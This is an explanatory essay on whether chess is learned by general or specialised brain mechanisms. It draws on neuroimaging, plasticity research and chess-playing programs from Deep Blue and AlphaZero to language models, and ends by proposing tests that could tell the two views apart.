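The most informative recent study examined what information the brain registers, not just which regions are active. Costantino, Bilalic and Op de Beeck (2025), in *Lower-Dimensional, Optimized Representations of High-Level Information in Chess Experts*, scanned 20 experts and 20 novices as they viewed 40 positions and judged whether each was better than the last. Half the positions contained a checkmate, and each of these was paired with a nearly identical position in which a single pawn prevented the checkmate. If a region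 registers only the board's appearance, the paired positions should produce similar patterns of activity, but if it registers checkmate, two checkmates should produce similar patterns even when they look different.

Experts and novices registered visual similarity about equally well. Experts' brains distinguished much more clearly between checkmates and other positions, and between different types of checkmate, in areas that included parts of the visual, parietal and prefrontal cortex. The researchers also measured how many independent dimensions the activity in each region varied along, using the participation ratio:

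PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

Here each λ is the amount of variation along one dimension. The ratio is 10 if the variation is spread evenly over ten dimensions, and 1 if it is all along one. In most regions the ratio was lower in experts, as one would expect if they had learned to describe positions with a smaller number of useful features. However, experts may also have seen sooner which positions were winning, and sorting the 40 boards into "winning" and "not winning" would by itself make their brain activity vary along fewer dimensions.

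*Low-Dimensional and Optimised Representations of High-Level Information in the Expert Brain* (2025), a fuller account of the work, adds that in experts more of this information is in frontal and parietal networks and less is in visual areas. These frontal and parietal networks take part in many kinds of demanding tasks, and neuroscientists call them domain-general.

These studies all compare people who play well with people who don't, so they can't show how a brain changes as somebody learns. *A Brain Imaging Study on … Chess Expertise and Visual Spatial Working Memory* (Hao, Chang and Li, 2026) also has this limitation. It found differences in brain structure and resting activity between nine strong young players in Beijing and 11 novices. The strong players were also better at remembering where a single target had appeared, but not at the harder task of comparing each position with the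 one before. These differences may have existed before the children learned chess.

### New skills in old circuits

Stanislas Dehaene's proposal about reading is part of a broader theory, neuronal recycling, in which cultural skills take over brain circuits that already do something similar. The circuits' original function then affects the new skill. For example, people recognise a cup whether its handle points left or right, but treating mirror images as the same thing makes it harder to distinguish b from d, which children learning to write often confuse.

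In 2010 Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults, of whom ten could not read and 22 had learned only as adults. In the brain's reading region, better readers showed a stronger response to writing, and people who could read showed a somewhat weaker response to faces. The weaker response to faces resembles what Boggan and colleagues found in chess players who had started young, but it is much better evidence of competition for space in the brain, because Dehaene and colleagues measured activity in the region itself.

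If chess also recycles old circuits, players everywhere should use roughly the same regions and struggle most where the game conflicts with what those regions did before. The areas that respond to chess pieces may be one example. But identifying pieces is the easiest part of the game, and nobody has found an equally convincing example of an old circuit being reused for planning.

The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued in *Beyond Modularity* (1992) that specialised modules can be the *result* of development. An infant's brain might start with circuits slightly better suited to one kind of input than another. The best-suited circuit handles more and more of that input, and eventually handles little else. She later called such circuits domain-relevant, to distinguish them from circuits that are domain-specific from the start.

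Adults with Williams syndrome often score near normal on face recognition tests, but Karmiloff-Smith and her colleagues found that they rely more on separate features and less on the arrangement of the whole face. They seem to have developed the skill by a different route, so their scores don't show that an innate face module has survived. A specialised ability in an adult, even one that looks intact, is therefore poor evidence that the infant had a mechanism for it.

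The face region may develop in this way. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face regions, though they did develop regions that responded to hands. But Kanwisher and colleagues found in 2020 that people blind from birth have a region in about the usual place that responds when they feel models of faces. The region's location seems to depend partly on connections that exist before a person has seen anything, even if the region needs some kind of experience to become specialised.

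### The argument from plasticity

Buller and Hardcastle accept that adult brains contain fairly specialised regions, but deny that genes specify them. They point out that if a person loses a finger, the brain area that responded to it shrinks and neighbouring areas expand into the space. When experimenters cut one of the nerves in a monkey's hand, the area that had served it began responding to other nerves almost immediately. This was too fast for new connections to have grown, so the area must already have been receiving signals from those nerves. They therefore call brain regions "domain dominant", meaning that each deals mostly, but not only, with one subject.

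A developing brain produces far more connections than it will keep, and activity determines which survive. If one of a young animal's eyes is kept shut during this period, the animal may never see properly with it, even though the eye is healthy. Buller and Hardcastle compare this to scarring, where genes explain how skin forms a scar but only a person's history of injuries explains the pattern of scars on their body.

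They also argue that there are too few genes to specify the brain's wiring. In 2000 they put the number of human genes at about 80,000, and current estimates are nearer 20,000. The brain has trillions of connections, so genes clearly can't specify each one. But a few instructions that cells follow repeatedly can lay out a very large structure, so the brain could still develop from an innate plan.

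An evolutionary psychologist could reply that modules are like programs, which need not occupy neat areas of the brain. Pinker wrote that modules probably look "like roadkill". Buller and Hardcastle answer that natural selection can change what a mind does only by changing genes that affect the brain's structure, so a theory of evolved modules can't ignore how that structure develops. They are right, but this doesn't rule out overlapping modules. Two mechanisms could share some tissue and still differ in what information they use and what they do with it.

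Buller and Hardcastle agree with Tooby and Cosmides that people could not learn everything they do through general rules alone, such as trial and error. They think the general mechanism is the process by which the brain shapes its own structure, forming specialised regions in response to whatever a person has to do. In their view, that process is the adaptation, much as a single process makes all of the immune system's antibodies.

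This could explain how a chess player acquires specialised circuits without inheriting them. But part of the process isn't learning, because it depends on cells in the eye that fire spontaneously before there is anything to see. Showing that an area of the brain can take over signals from a neighbouring nerve also doesn't explain how someone discovers that a knight can attack two pieces at once.

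### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

According to a bolder theory, the universal learning hypothesis, one general learning system produces nearly all of a person's mental skills. On this view, genes supply a learning procedure, a system of rewards, a rough layout for the brain and a few simple circuits, and the rest develops through experience.

One argument for a general learning ability is that the cortex, the brain's folded outer part, looks much the same everywhere. Most of it has six layers containing similar types of cell. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation, and that an area becomes visual or auditory because of what it is connected to.

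The best-known test of this idea used ferrets, which are born with very immature brains. Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets, removing some of the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the eye and cutting the fibres that carry sound signals towards the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye grew into the vacant space, so the auditory cortex received signals from the eye. In 2000 the team reported that many cells there responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. These cells formed a map similar to the one in the visual cortex but less orderly.

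To find out what the animals experienced, the researchers rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a reward when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light, and showed the lights only where the normal side would process them. When they then showed lights to the rewired side, the ferrets went to the spout for lights, even after the researchers had destroyed the remaining visual pathway on that side. When the researchers also destroyed the auditory cortex, the ferrets stopped responding to those lights as lights, so they had evidently been using it to see.

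However, they could not make out stripes as fine as normal ferrets could. The tests also required them only to respond to lights and stripes, which is much simpler than recognising objects.

Some blind people can find their way around by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. In 2011 Lore Thaler and colleagues scanned two people who did this and found that the echoes activated parts of the cortex that normally process sight. Here too, an area that usually serves one sense had come to process information from another.

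Supporters of the universal learning hypothesis also think that the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, send information to the right place. In their view, these structures learn from rewards which brain areas should pass their results to which others. For a chess player, this might mean learning when to stop looking for attacks and check the opponent's reply. The idea is plausible, but the chess studies hardly test it. One study in Williams and colleagues' review found that the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, was smaller in players with more years of experience, but it isn't clear what that would mean for the theory.

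### How far the evidence goes

Specialised regions lie in roughly the same places in different people. If the cortex could learn anything anywhere, we might expect one person's face region to be where another's reading region is. Supporters of general learning reply that signals from the eyes and ears arrive at the same places in everybody, and that nearly everybody sees a lot of faces. The reading region gives this reply some support, because its place is just as consistent even though people have to learn to read. In 2016 Zeynep Saygin and colleagues reported that brain connections measured in five-year-olds who couldn't yet read predicted where the region would be three years later.

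Still, something has to produce those connections, and genes give the brain some structure before it learns anything. In mice, changing the activity of a single gene, *Emx2*, makes the visual areas larger or smaller, while other areas shrink or grow in turn. Such genes determine where areas form and how big they are. They might also make some areas better than others at learning certain things, which would be enough to support a moderate version of the case for specialised mechanisms.

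The effects of brain damage are harder for the universal learning hypothesis to explain. A boy known as Adam had meningitis when he was one day old. Martha Farah and colleagues reported in 2000 that at 16 he was still severely impaired at recognising faces, but much less impaired at recognising most objects. Any healthy part of his cortex that could learn to recognise faces had had 16 years to do so. Yet children whose left side of the brain is damaged early in life usually learn to speak, often with the right side. So the brain can relocate some abilities but not others, which fits neither a cortex that is equally good at everything nor a set of fixed modules.

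The cortex also contains only about a fifth of the brain's neurons, and older structures beneath it help to produce fear, hunger and the sense of where one is. Even if the whole cortex were one general learner, people could still have specialised ways of learning what to fear or how to get home. This matters less for chess, since a player could learn the game mostly with the cortex.

The rewired ferrets are also less relevant to chess than they may seem, because learning a strategy may require something quite different from the first stages of sight and hearing. Those stages both find patterns in signals from rows of sense cells, so it is perhaps unsurprising that similar tissue can do either.

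### Does it matter where chess is in the brain?

Finding where a master's brain stores knowledge of pawn formations would not show whether a general or a specialised mechanism learned it. If the knowledge were all in one small region, a specialised mechanism might have acquired it, but a general learner could also store everything about chess in one place. If it were scattered across the brain, several specialised mechanisms might each have learned a part, or a general one might have used whatever space was free. For the same reason, establishing whether chess players use the fusiform face area would reveal little about how they learned. A general learning procedure could have trained that region for chess, and players who don't use it could have a general learner elsewhere.

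Plasticity is more relevant than location, because it concerns how regions acquire their skills. But the parts of the cortex could all learn by the same procedure and still be separate, specialised learners. The rewired ferrets are consistent with this, since their auditory cortex learned to see instead of to hear.

The frontal and parietal networks that Costantino and colleagues studied are better candidates for a general learner than the face region, because they take part in chess, arithmetic and many other demanding tasks. But they may only hold information and direct attention while other parts of the brain do the learning.

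## What do chess-playing programs show about human learning?

The designers of a chess program know how it learns because they wrote its learning procedure, whereas brain scans don't reveal how a person learned chess. If a program can learn chess without starting from specialised knowledge, then a mind could in principle do so too, which challenges the view that a general learner couldn't work. But this would show only that such a procedure is sufficient, and people might learn chess in some other way.

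### A program built for chess

In 1997 Deep Blue, a computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match. Its designers and the grandmasters who helped them decided which features of a position matter, such as the number of pieces on each side and the safety of the king. Programs of this type combine the features into a single score:

v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ measures one feature, and each w is the weight the program gives it. If the program values a rook at five points and a knight at three, being a rook ahead and a knight behind adds two points to White's score. The program then searches moves and replies, skipping any line of play it can prove is no better than one it has already found.

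Deep Blue is about as domain-specific as a mechanism can be, and natural selection had no opportunity to build a chess mechanism of that sort. People supplied most of Deep Blue's knowledge of chess, so it shows little about how anyone could learn the game.

### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Its developers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave it the rules of the game but no human games or advice about good moves.

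AlphaZero contains a neural network that takes in a position and produces two things. One is a probability for each possible move, and the other is an estimate, v, of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The network's numerical settings are random at first, so its outputs are worthless. They improve through a loop:

1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to promising positions, and that it has not yet tried often.
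2. It picks a move at random, but moves that it tried in more of the simulations have a higher chance.
3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and records the result, z, as −1, 0 or 1.
4. It adjusts the network's settings to bring v closer to z, and the network's move probabilities closer to the share of simulations that each move received.

The program then plays more games with the improved network. The adjustments in step 4 reduce this quantity:

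loss = (z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + …) + c × (sum of the squared settings)

Each p is the probability the network gave to a move, each π is that move's share of the simulations, and the last term discourages extreme settings. If the network estimated 0.2 for a position and that side went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. With an estimate of 0.9, it would be 0.01.

Suppose the program reaches the position where a knight fork wins a rook. The network has already learned that a player who is a rook ahead usually wins, but it gives the fork a probability of only 2 per cent. The program still tries the fork in a few simulations. These win the rook and lead to promising positions, so the program tries the fork more often, perhaps in 70 per cent of the simulations. Step 4 then raises the network's probability for the fork from 2 per cent towards 70. After enough examples,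 the network gives forks a high probability before the search begins.

Silver and colleagues used the same procedure for chess, for Go, and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces change sides and can return to the board. In each game they compared AlphaZero with one of the strongest existing programs:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
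| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Wins in a 100-game match | 28 | 90 | 60 |
| Draws | 72 | 2 | 0 |
| Losses | 0 | 8 | 40 |

The short training times depended on 5,000 specialised chips that generated games in parallel.

Silver and colleagues used nearly identical settings to train AlphaZero on chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate copy for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. In Margolis and Laurence's terms, only AlphaZero's type of processing is general, because each trained copy is a mechanism with a single domain.

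In 2019 Julian Schrittwieser and others at DeepMind described MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that plans without using the rules. AlphaZero's simulations use the rules to work out which position follows each move. MuZero instead learns to predict what matters about a move's consequences. It is still given the legal moves in the actual position and the result of each game. It played chess about as well as AlphaZero, and the same design learned 57 Atari video games, again with a separate copy for each.

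### What the programmers built in

Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero learned "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputes this description. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats the mind of a person or a machine as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate forms of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and almost no *a*. AlphaZero had some of all three. Its designers arranged the network's inputs as an eight-by-eight grid, with a separate layer for each type of piece. They also wrote a code for moves, supplied the rules and the search method, and defined success as winning. They used a type of network that readily recognises the same pattern in different places on the board.

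Marcus compares AlphaZero with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari games, which was not given the rules of the games and could not search through possible moves. He suspects that the Atari program would have failed at Go, and infers that AlphaZero did so well partly because of its additional innate structure. The inference is plausible, but he had no test of the Atari program on Go to support it.

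But very little of this structure is specific to chess. DeepMind had developed the method for Go, and Silver and colleagues thought it suited chess less well. A Go pattern means much the same anywhere on the board, whereas a pawn's options depend on how far it has advanced, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. When they replaced the code for moves with a plain list of possible moves, AlphaZero learned slightly more slowly but ended up almost as strong. Its programmers did not specify that a rook is worth more than a knight, or how to begin a game, but it learned on its own to play the 12 openings that people play most often.

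The rules are specific to chess, but a human beginner gets those from a teacher. Apart from the rules, the program has only a method for looking ahead when two players take turns and a clear result at the end of the game. Both would help with any game of this type.

Marcus's stronger argument compares AlphaZero with people. Someone who has learned Go can play on a larger board, try to lose on purpose, or say whether a position is symmetrical. AlphaZero would need new training for the first two and could not do the third. It also can't learn the rules of a new game from an explanation. Marcus doubts that people are born with a method for searching through moves. He thinks they probably learn to look ahead by combining an understanding of time, causes and other people's intentions with an ability to weigh benefits and drawbacks.

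If Marcus is right, a learner needs a good deal of innate structure, but that structure need not be specialised. He says that innate algorithms, representational formats and knowledge (his a, r and k) could each be domain-specific or domain-general, and his list of candidates includes both kinds. It has ways of representing paths and obstacles, but also causality and the weighing of costs and benefits, which apply to every subject. His argument counts against a learner that starts with nothing, which the no-free-lunch theorems already rule out, but not against a general learner with innate ideas about causes.

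### Learning chess from written games

Other networks learn chess from game records instead of by playing against themselves. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), a network based on the language model Llama reached an estimated rating of 2630 in games against versions of the chess program Stockfish. A Google DeepMind network trained to imitate Stockfish's evaluations reached 2682 in the same comparison.

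A network trained on records of chess games learns the kind of play in those records, and may not learn how to win. The programmer Adam Karvonen trained one on games in which a strong program always played White. The network's estimated rating was about 2000 as White but only 1301 overall.

All of these networks were trained only on chess. A general language model is more like a general learner, because its developers train a single network on text about almost every subject, including chess. The model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and most developers then train it further to reason and follow instructions.

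The early results were poor or erratic. Even after extra training on chess, a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, lost every game against Stockfish's weakest level because it repeatedly made illegal moves. GPT-3.5 had an estimated rating of about 1750 in 2023, but many later models were much weaker. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that only one of the models it tested, OpenAI's o3, played better than the average Chess.com user, who was rated 611.

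Models have since become much stronger. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several models each play 32 games against chess programs of different strengths. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated about 2201 on the scale of the chess website Lichess, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about 2071. Gemini would beat most people who play online. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on the same scale, so by the Elo formula Gemini would score about 4.5 points in 100 games against a grandmaster with that rating.

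These ratings are rough, since 32 games can easily leave an error of 100 points. Other tests use different scales, and in April Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that one leaderboard put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1869. Newer models are probably stronger.

Developers don't publish how much chess their models' training data contains. It could be a lot, since Lichess alone offers billions of games, and there are centuries of chess books. So it is hard to say how efficiently the models learn, and they may mostly repeat what was in that data.

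*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of memorised openings. The researchers gave models the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves, and allowed four attempts at each move. Weaker models often needed more than ten extra attempts in a game, and only about 10 to 20 per cent of these came in the first half. The strongest models needed fewer than 0.2 extra attempts per game. Memory for openings doesn't explain which models won, though. When the researchers started each game from one of 20 set openings, the ranking hardly changed.

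*Chess Puzzles* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, is a harder test because it uses 100 generated positions that no model can have read about. Each position has one best move. When the test came out in December 2025, every model found that move in fewer than 40 per cent of the positions. Five human players tried samples of 20 positions, which turned out to be slightly harder than the full set. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, each found the best move in 75 per cent of their positions, and the weakest found it in 40 per cent.

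In late 2025, the models were still weak in unfamiliar positions. But memory alone can't explain how the best models play now. There are so many possible games that most soon reach a position nobody has recorded, and a model that could only repeat recorded moves would then start to lose pieces.

Unlike AlphaZero, a single language model can play many games. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested models on ten games, including chess, draughts, poker, bargaining and a team word game. In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first at chess but eighth out of ten at poker. A single learner can evidently acquire very uneven skills, so uneven skills in a person would be weak evidence of separate learning mechanisms.

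Bhaskar and colleagues also connected a small language model to a network that already played chess at a nearly superhuman level. After further training, the combination reached a rating of 2697, close to that of the median grandmaster. Early in training, it was rated 1782. A version that received each position as text, without help from the chess network, was rated 514, the same as a model that lost all its games.

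This partly resembles Carruthers's proposal that language joins the outputs of specialised modules. But here one component already specialised in chess, which is something no human beginner has, and another procedure had done most of the learning beforehand.

### Is a language model a general learner?

*No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) argues that neither people nor language models are general learners. The paper is about language learning, but most of its argument also applies to chess. The argument depends on what "general" means, and the paper considers several possible meanings.

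A general learner might be one with no biases at all. Chemla and Nefdt say that no such learner exists, which also follows from the no-free-lunch theorems. A weaker definition allows the learner to have biases, as long as it could acquire any language with enough training. Chemla and Nefdt note that the mathematical results about this kind of learner concern restricted sets of languages and training that may never end, but a chess player can train only for a lifetime.

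"General" might also mean ordinary, in which case almost any learner could be expected to succeed. Chemla and Nefdt argue that today's language models are not general in this sense. They estimate that laboratories have tried millions of models over the past few decades. The laboratories kept and improved the ones that did well on language tests and discarded the rest, much as natural selection would. The models they kept may therefore have biases that suit human language, even though nobody wrote any grammar into them. If so, their success doesn't show that a child could learn to speak without similar biases.

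This argument is weaker for chess. Developers selected models mainly for language, programming and other useful work. Chess probably had little influence, though developers now pay attention to it as a test. If designs selected for other reasons can also learn chess, they are similar to the human brain as defenders of a general learning ability see it. The models' training did include chess, but people have to study the game too.

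Finally, a learner might be general because it treats every subject the same way. Chemla and Nefdt point out that one can't assume this about a language model just because it is a single network. A large network could contain two smaller ones, each suited to one task, and a component that sends each input to the right one. A language model could therefore contain a chess part and a cookery part that work largely independently.

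A trained network could contain separate parts for chess and cookery, but the developers didn't put them there. At the start of training, the network has no such division, and the same procedure adjusts all of it. If separate parts emerge, they are products of learning, like a grandmaster's specialised skill. By Margolis and Laurence's definition, the untrained network together with its training procedure is a general learner, whatever structure the finished model has. Chemla and Nefdt are right that nothing can learn without biases, but a general learner in this sense can have as many as it needs.

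### How many games does a learner need?

AlphaZero's 44 million games are far more than any person could play. In October 2026 Roman Shogdzhiev, aged 11, needed only one more qualifying tournament result to become a grandmaster, according to ChessBase's *Second GM norm puts 11-year-old Shogdzhiev on course for historic achievement* (2026). Had he played 100 games a day since birth, he would have played a little over 400,000, about 1 per cent of AlphaZero's total.

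This comparison exaggerates the difference in some ways. AlphaZero ended up much stronger than any grandmaster, so it must have passed grandmaster strength well before its training ended. Its designers also had little reason to limit the number of games, because their computers could generate so many. A boy who plays chess can learn from teachers, books and other people's games, while AlphaZero had only its own games. But nobody plays 100 games a day from birth, so the boy's real total must be far below 400,000. People clearly need much less experience of chess than AlphaZero did.

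One explanation is that evolution gives people a head start. The brain had been evolving for hundreds of millions of years before anyone played chess, whereas AlphaZero's network began with random settings. On this view, AlphaZero's training should be compared with that whole evolutionary history as well as the player's own games. Chemla and Nefdt consider a similar defence of language models, which are trained on far more words than a child hears. They reply that a model whose training stands in for evolution may be a model of humanity, but not of an individual person.

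Some people go further and say that evolution is a kind of learning. Marcus thinks this stretches the word "learning" so far that it covers every possible view, and that one might as well say rocks learn their shape. He sees evolution as a way of building knowledge into a creature before it learns anything.

The head start could consist of specialised mechanisms for space, objects and other people, of biases that help with any subject (such as an expectation that effects have causes), or of both, but it can't consist of knowledge of chess. Childhood adds to it, since a six-year-old beginner has spent years watching things move, listening to explanations and playing simpler games. The small number of games that people need is therefore good evidence that they don't start out like AlphaZero. It is much weaker evidence against a general learner, because one with useful biases and six years of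 experience would also learn faster than a network with random settings.

### From programs to people

Deep Blue, AlphaZero and the networks that imitate Stockfish all play chess extremely well, but in different ways. At most one of these ways can be close to how people play, and perhaps none is. Playing well is therefore poor evidence that a program plays the way people do.

Chess programs can examine far more positions than human players do. In one minute, AlphaZero examined about 4.8 million positions and Stockfish about 4.2 billion. The strongest players in Gobet's study considered an average of 58 positions in up to half an hour. Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's search "arguably" more like a human's than Stockfish's because it concentrates on promising moves, but it still examined more than 80,000 times as many positions as those players did.

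Networks that don't search are more relevant to the theory of chunks. The chess network that Bhaskar and colleagues used plays at a nearly superhuman level by judging only the current position. So recognising patterns can be enough for very strong play, which fits the theory. But nobody designed this network to learn as people do, unlike EPAM and CHREST, which their developers tested against human memory and errors.

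In the Bayesian version of the argument from chess, the programs matter mainly to people who put the odds that humans have a general learner near zero because they doubted one could work at all. Those people should now raise their odds. The programs also support the claim that a general learner could learn chess, but defenders of the argument already assumed this. The programs don't show that specialised mechanisms would have failed to learn it.

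Nobody seems to have built a program that starts with separate mechanisms for space, objects, number and other people's intentions, and learns chess using only those. Its designers would have to decide how to present a chess position to each mechanism and how to combine the mechanisms' outputs into a move. If the program worked without any general learning procedure to connect its parts, Barrett and Kurzban's suggestion would have an existence proof too.

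## What evidence could settle the question?

To find out whether people learn chess with specialised mechanisms alone, researchers need evidence about people. A program that learned chess that way wouldn't show that people do. The two views also have to predict different results, and some psychologists doubt that they do, because they think the two sides don't really disagree.

### Levels of description

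In *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) trace the dispute over modules to a confusion between levels of analysis, which are different ways of describing the same thing. For example, one can describe vanilla ice cream by its taste, the structure of the vanillin molecule, or the physics of the particles in that molecule. These descriptions don't compete, so a drawing of the molecule isn't flawed because it leaves out the taste.

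They distinguish an intentional, a functional and an implementational level for the mind. If a chess player forks a king and a rook, the three descriptions might be:

- Intentional: the player noticed that the knight could attack both pieces and decided to move it.
- Functional: one mechanism worked out where the knight could land, another recognised the fork, and another compared it with other moves.
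- Implementational: certain neurons in the visual and frontal cortex fired in a certain order.

At the functional level, a player's thinking consists entirely of mechanisms taking in information, processing it and passing on the results. Even the player's sense of being in charge has to come from these mechanisms.

In Pietraszewski and Wertz's view, Fodor described the mind at the intentional level. His modules are the parts a person can't control or inspect, and his central systems are more or less the person. Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, so when they say the mind consists of modules, they include the mechanisms behind slow, deliberate thought. Critics who have Fodor's modules in mind take this claim to mean that the mind is a bundle of reflexes with nobody in control.

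Chiappe and a co-author objected in 2012 that a new problem won't always fit an existing module, and that "sometimes we actually have to think about a problem". Barrett and Kurzban replied that whatever people use to think about a problem must have evolved too. Pietraszewski and Wertz, who use this exchange as an example, side with Barrett and Kurzban because the "we" who think belong to the intentional level. By the same reasoning, beginners' hard thinking about their moves isn't evidence for a general learning ability, since any theory about the mechanisms has to explain it.

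This refutes a bad argument, but it doesn't settle whether learning chess requires a general learning ability. A general learner is a mechanism, so the dispute is already at the functional level.

Pietraszewski and Wertz also point out that functional descriptions can be coarse or fine. The digestive system is a mechanism, and so are the small intestine and the tiny projections on its lining that absorb nutrients. They conclude that it isn't very meaningful to ask how many mechanisms there are. Even if this means we can't meaningfully ask whether a *single* mechanism learns both chess and cookery, we can still ask whether the same parts are used in learning both. However one counts mechanisms, bread and meat pass through the same stomach, while different enzymes break down starch and protein.

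### Is the disagreement empirical?

In *Making sense of the modularity debate*, Egeland (2024) replies that the two sides do disagree about domain specificity. Egeland also disputes the claim that massive modularity follows from the theory of natural selection. Pietraszewski and Wertz call it "boringly axiomatic" because, they argue, only natural selection can build complex mechanisms.

To show what does follow from the theory, Egeland uses a simplified form of the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average value of a trait:

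Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the value of the trait, w is the number of offspring, and a bar means an average. Suppose half the population has a trait (z = 1) and three offspring each, while the other half lacks it (z = 0) and has one offspring each. The covariance is 0.5 and the average number of offspring is 2, so the average value of the trait rises by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75.

With a few more assumptions, this equation yields Hamilton's rule, but it doesn't yield the claim that every mental mechanism is domain-specific, because the trait could just as well be a better general learning ability. Egeland concludes that only observation and experiment can settle the matter, and asks both sides to state which features they mean by "module" and derive predictions from them.

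That seems right, but good predictions are hard to find. Egeland's example is whether people who do well on one mental test should do well on others, but specialised mechanisms could produce that correlation too.

Villena (2023), in *Massive Modularity*, proposes using massive modularity to find hypotheses instead of defending it as a description of the mind. A researcher picks a problem our ancestors faced, imagines a mechanism that would have solved it, and derives a prediction that would otherwise seem unlikely. For example, the hypothesis that anger evolved as a way to bargain for better treatment led to the successful prediction that people are less angry at someone who gained a lot by harming them.

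Villena thinks such successes support the particular hypothesis, not massive modularity. The same method has also produced incompatible hypotheses, for example that homicide is an adaptation and that it is a by-product of other adaptations.

A researcher could apply the method to chess. If beginners judge threats with a mechanism that evolved for watching predators, they might overlook attacks by pieces that move backwards, since predators rarely attack while retreating. Finding this error would support the idea that the mechanism contributes to chess, but it wouldn't show that specialised mechanisms do all the learning. Somebody who believes in a general learner could also make the same prediction.

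### What behaviour can reveal

In *What can evolutionary psychology tell us about cognitive architecture?*, Dickins (2003) argues that we can't tell from behaviour alone which theory of how the mind is organised is right, because many procedures can produce the same behaviour. For instance, two people could both add the numbers from 1 to 100 and get 5,050, one by adding them one at a time and the other by using the formula n(n + 1)/2.

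Timing and mistakes can distinguish different procedures even when they produce the same answer. For example, someone who adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time will take about ten times as long as they would to add those from 1 to 100, while someone who uses the formula for the sum will take about as long for either. Chase and Simon used chess players' pauses in a similar way to find out which pieces the players remembered together. Timing and mistakes are much less useful for distinguishing two mechanisms that follow the same procedure.

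### One mechanism or many copies?

In *Duplications and domain-generality*, Endress (2019) argues that many abilities that look general rely on separate copies of one mechanism. Similarly, if a company has a motorcycle factory and a piano factory, the same cleaners might work in both, or each factory might employ its own. Seeing that both floors are clean isn't enough to tell whether the factories share cleaners.

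Endress's main example is the ability to notice that two things are the same. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues had seven-month-old babies listen to made-up words such as *ledidi* and *wijeje*, in which the last two syllables match. The babies then distinguished new words with the same pattern, such as *bapopo*, from words with a different one, such as *babapo*. People can also detect repeated tones and pictures, and bees can detect repeated colours and smells.

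This apparently general ability has odd gaps. Adults easily learn that the first and last vowels of a made-up word match, but fail to learn the same pattern in consonants. Rats learn both equally well, so the difficulty can't lie in the sounds themselves.

In another experiment, adults heard sequences such as noun–noun–verb and had to learn that the first two words were of the same type. Most failed, even after they had practised sorting nouns from verbs and been told to look for a pattern in them. They succeeded when the types were animals and clothes.

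Endress thinks people have separate detectors for vowels, tones, pictures and so on, but none for consonants or for most sequences of nouns and verbs. Evolution often copies things and then modifies the copies. For example, monkeys and apes in Africa and Asia have three-colour vision because a gene for a light-sensitive protein was duplicated. Simple brain circuits might have multiplied in a similar way.

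A single central detector with poor connections to some kinds of material could leave the same gaps. Endress also has to explain how babies and bees can carry a pattern from one sense to another. Endress suggests that a repeated syllable is also a repeated sound and a repeated object, with a separate detector for each level. But a top-level detector that responded to repeated objects of any kind would itself be fairly general.

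Learning chess positions and melodies at the same rate would not show that one mechanism learns both. Suppose each example gives a learner a 20 per cent chance of storing a pattern. After ten examples, the chance of having stored it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. People could reach 89 per cent with both chess positions and melodies if one mechanism learned both, or if two identical mechanisms each learned one.

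In the second case, a chess learner would have to use a copy meant for something else, perhaps visual scenes, or develop a new one through practice.

### Four possible tests

Some results would still be more likely under one view than the other. In this table, "separate learners" includes copies of one mechanism and mechanisms that work differently.

| Test | One general learner | Separate learners | What could mislead |
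|---|---|---|---|
| Learning two things at once | Each slows the other, however different the subjects | Only similar subjects slow each other | Both tasks also need attention |
| Brain damage | Damage to the learner affects every subject | A patient may be unable to learn one subject but learn others normally | Damage may cut an intact learner off from one kind of information |
| Speed of learning | People who learn one subject fast learn others fast | Speeds in different subjects may be unrelated | Something else may affect how well every learner works |
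| Games that fit or violate expectations about space and agents | Equally easy, if complexity and experience are equal | Violations make a game harder to learn | A general learner may have biases too |

### Learning two things at once

In 2006 Christopher Conway and Morten Christiansen gave people a mix of sequences from two artificial grammars, which are invented rules about the order of items. People learned both grammars when one used colours and the other used tones, but had much more trouble when both used the same kind of material. This result would be expected if colours and tones have separate learning mechanisms.

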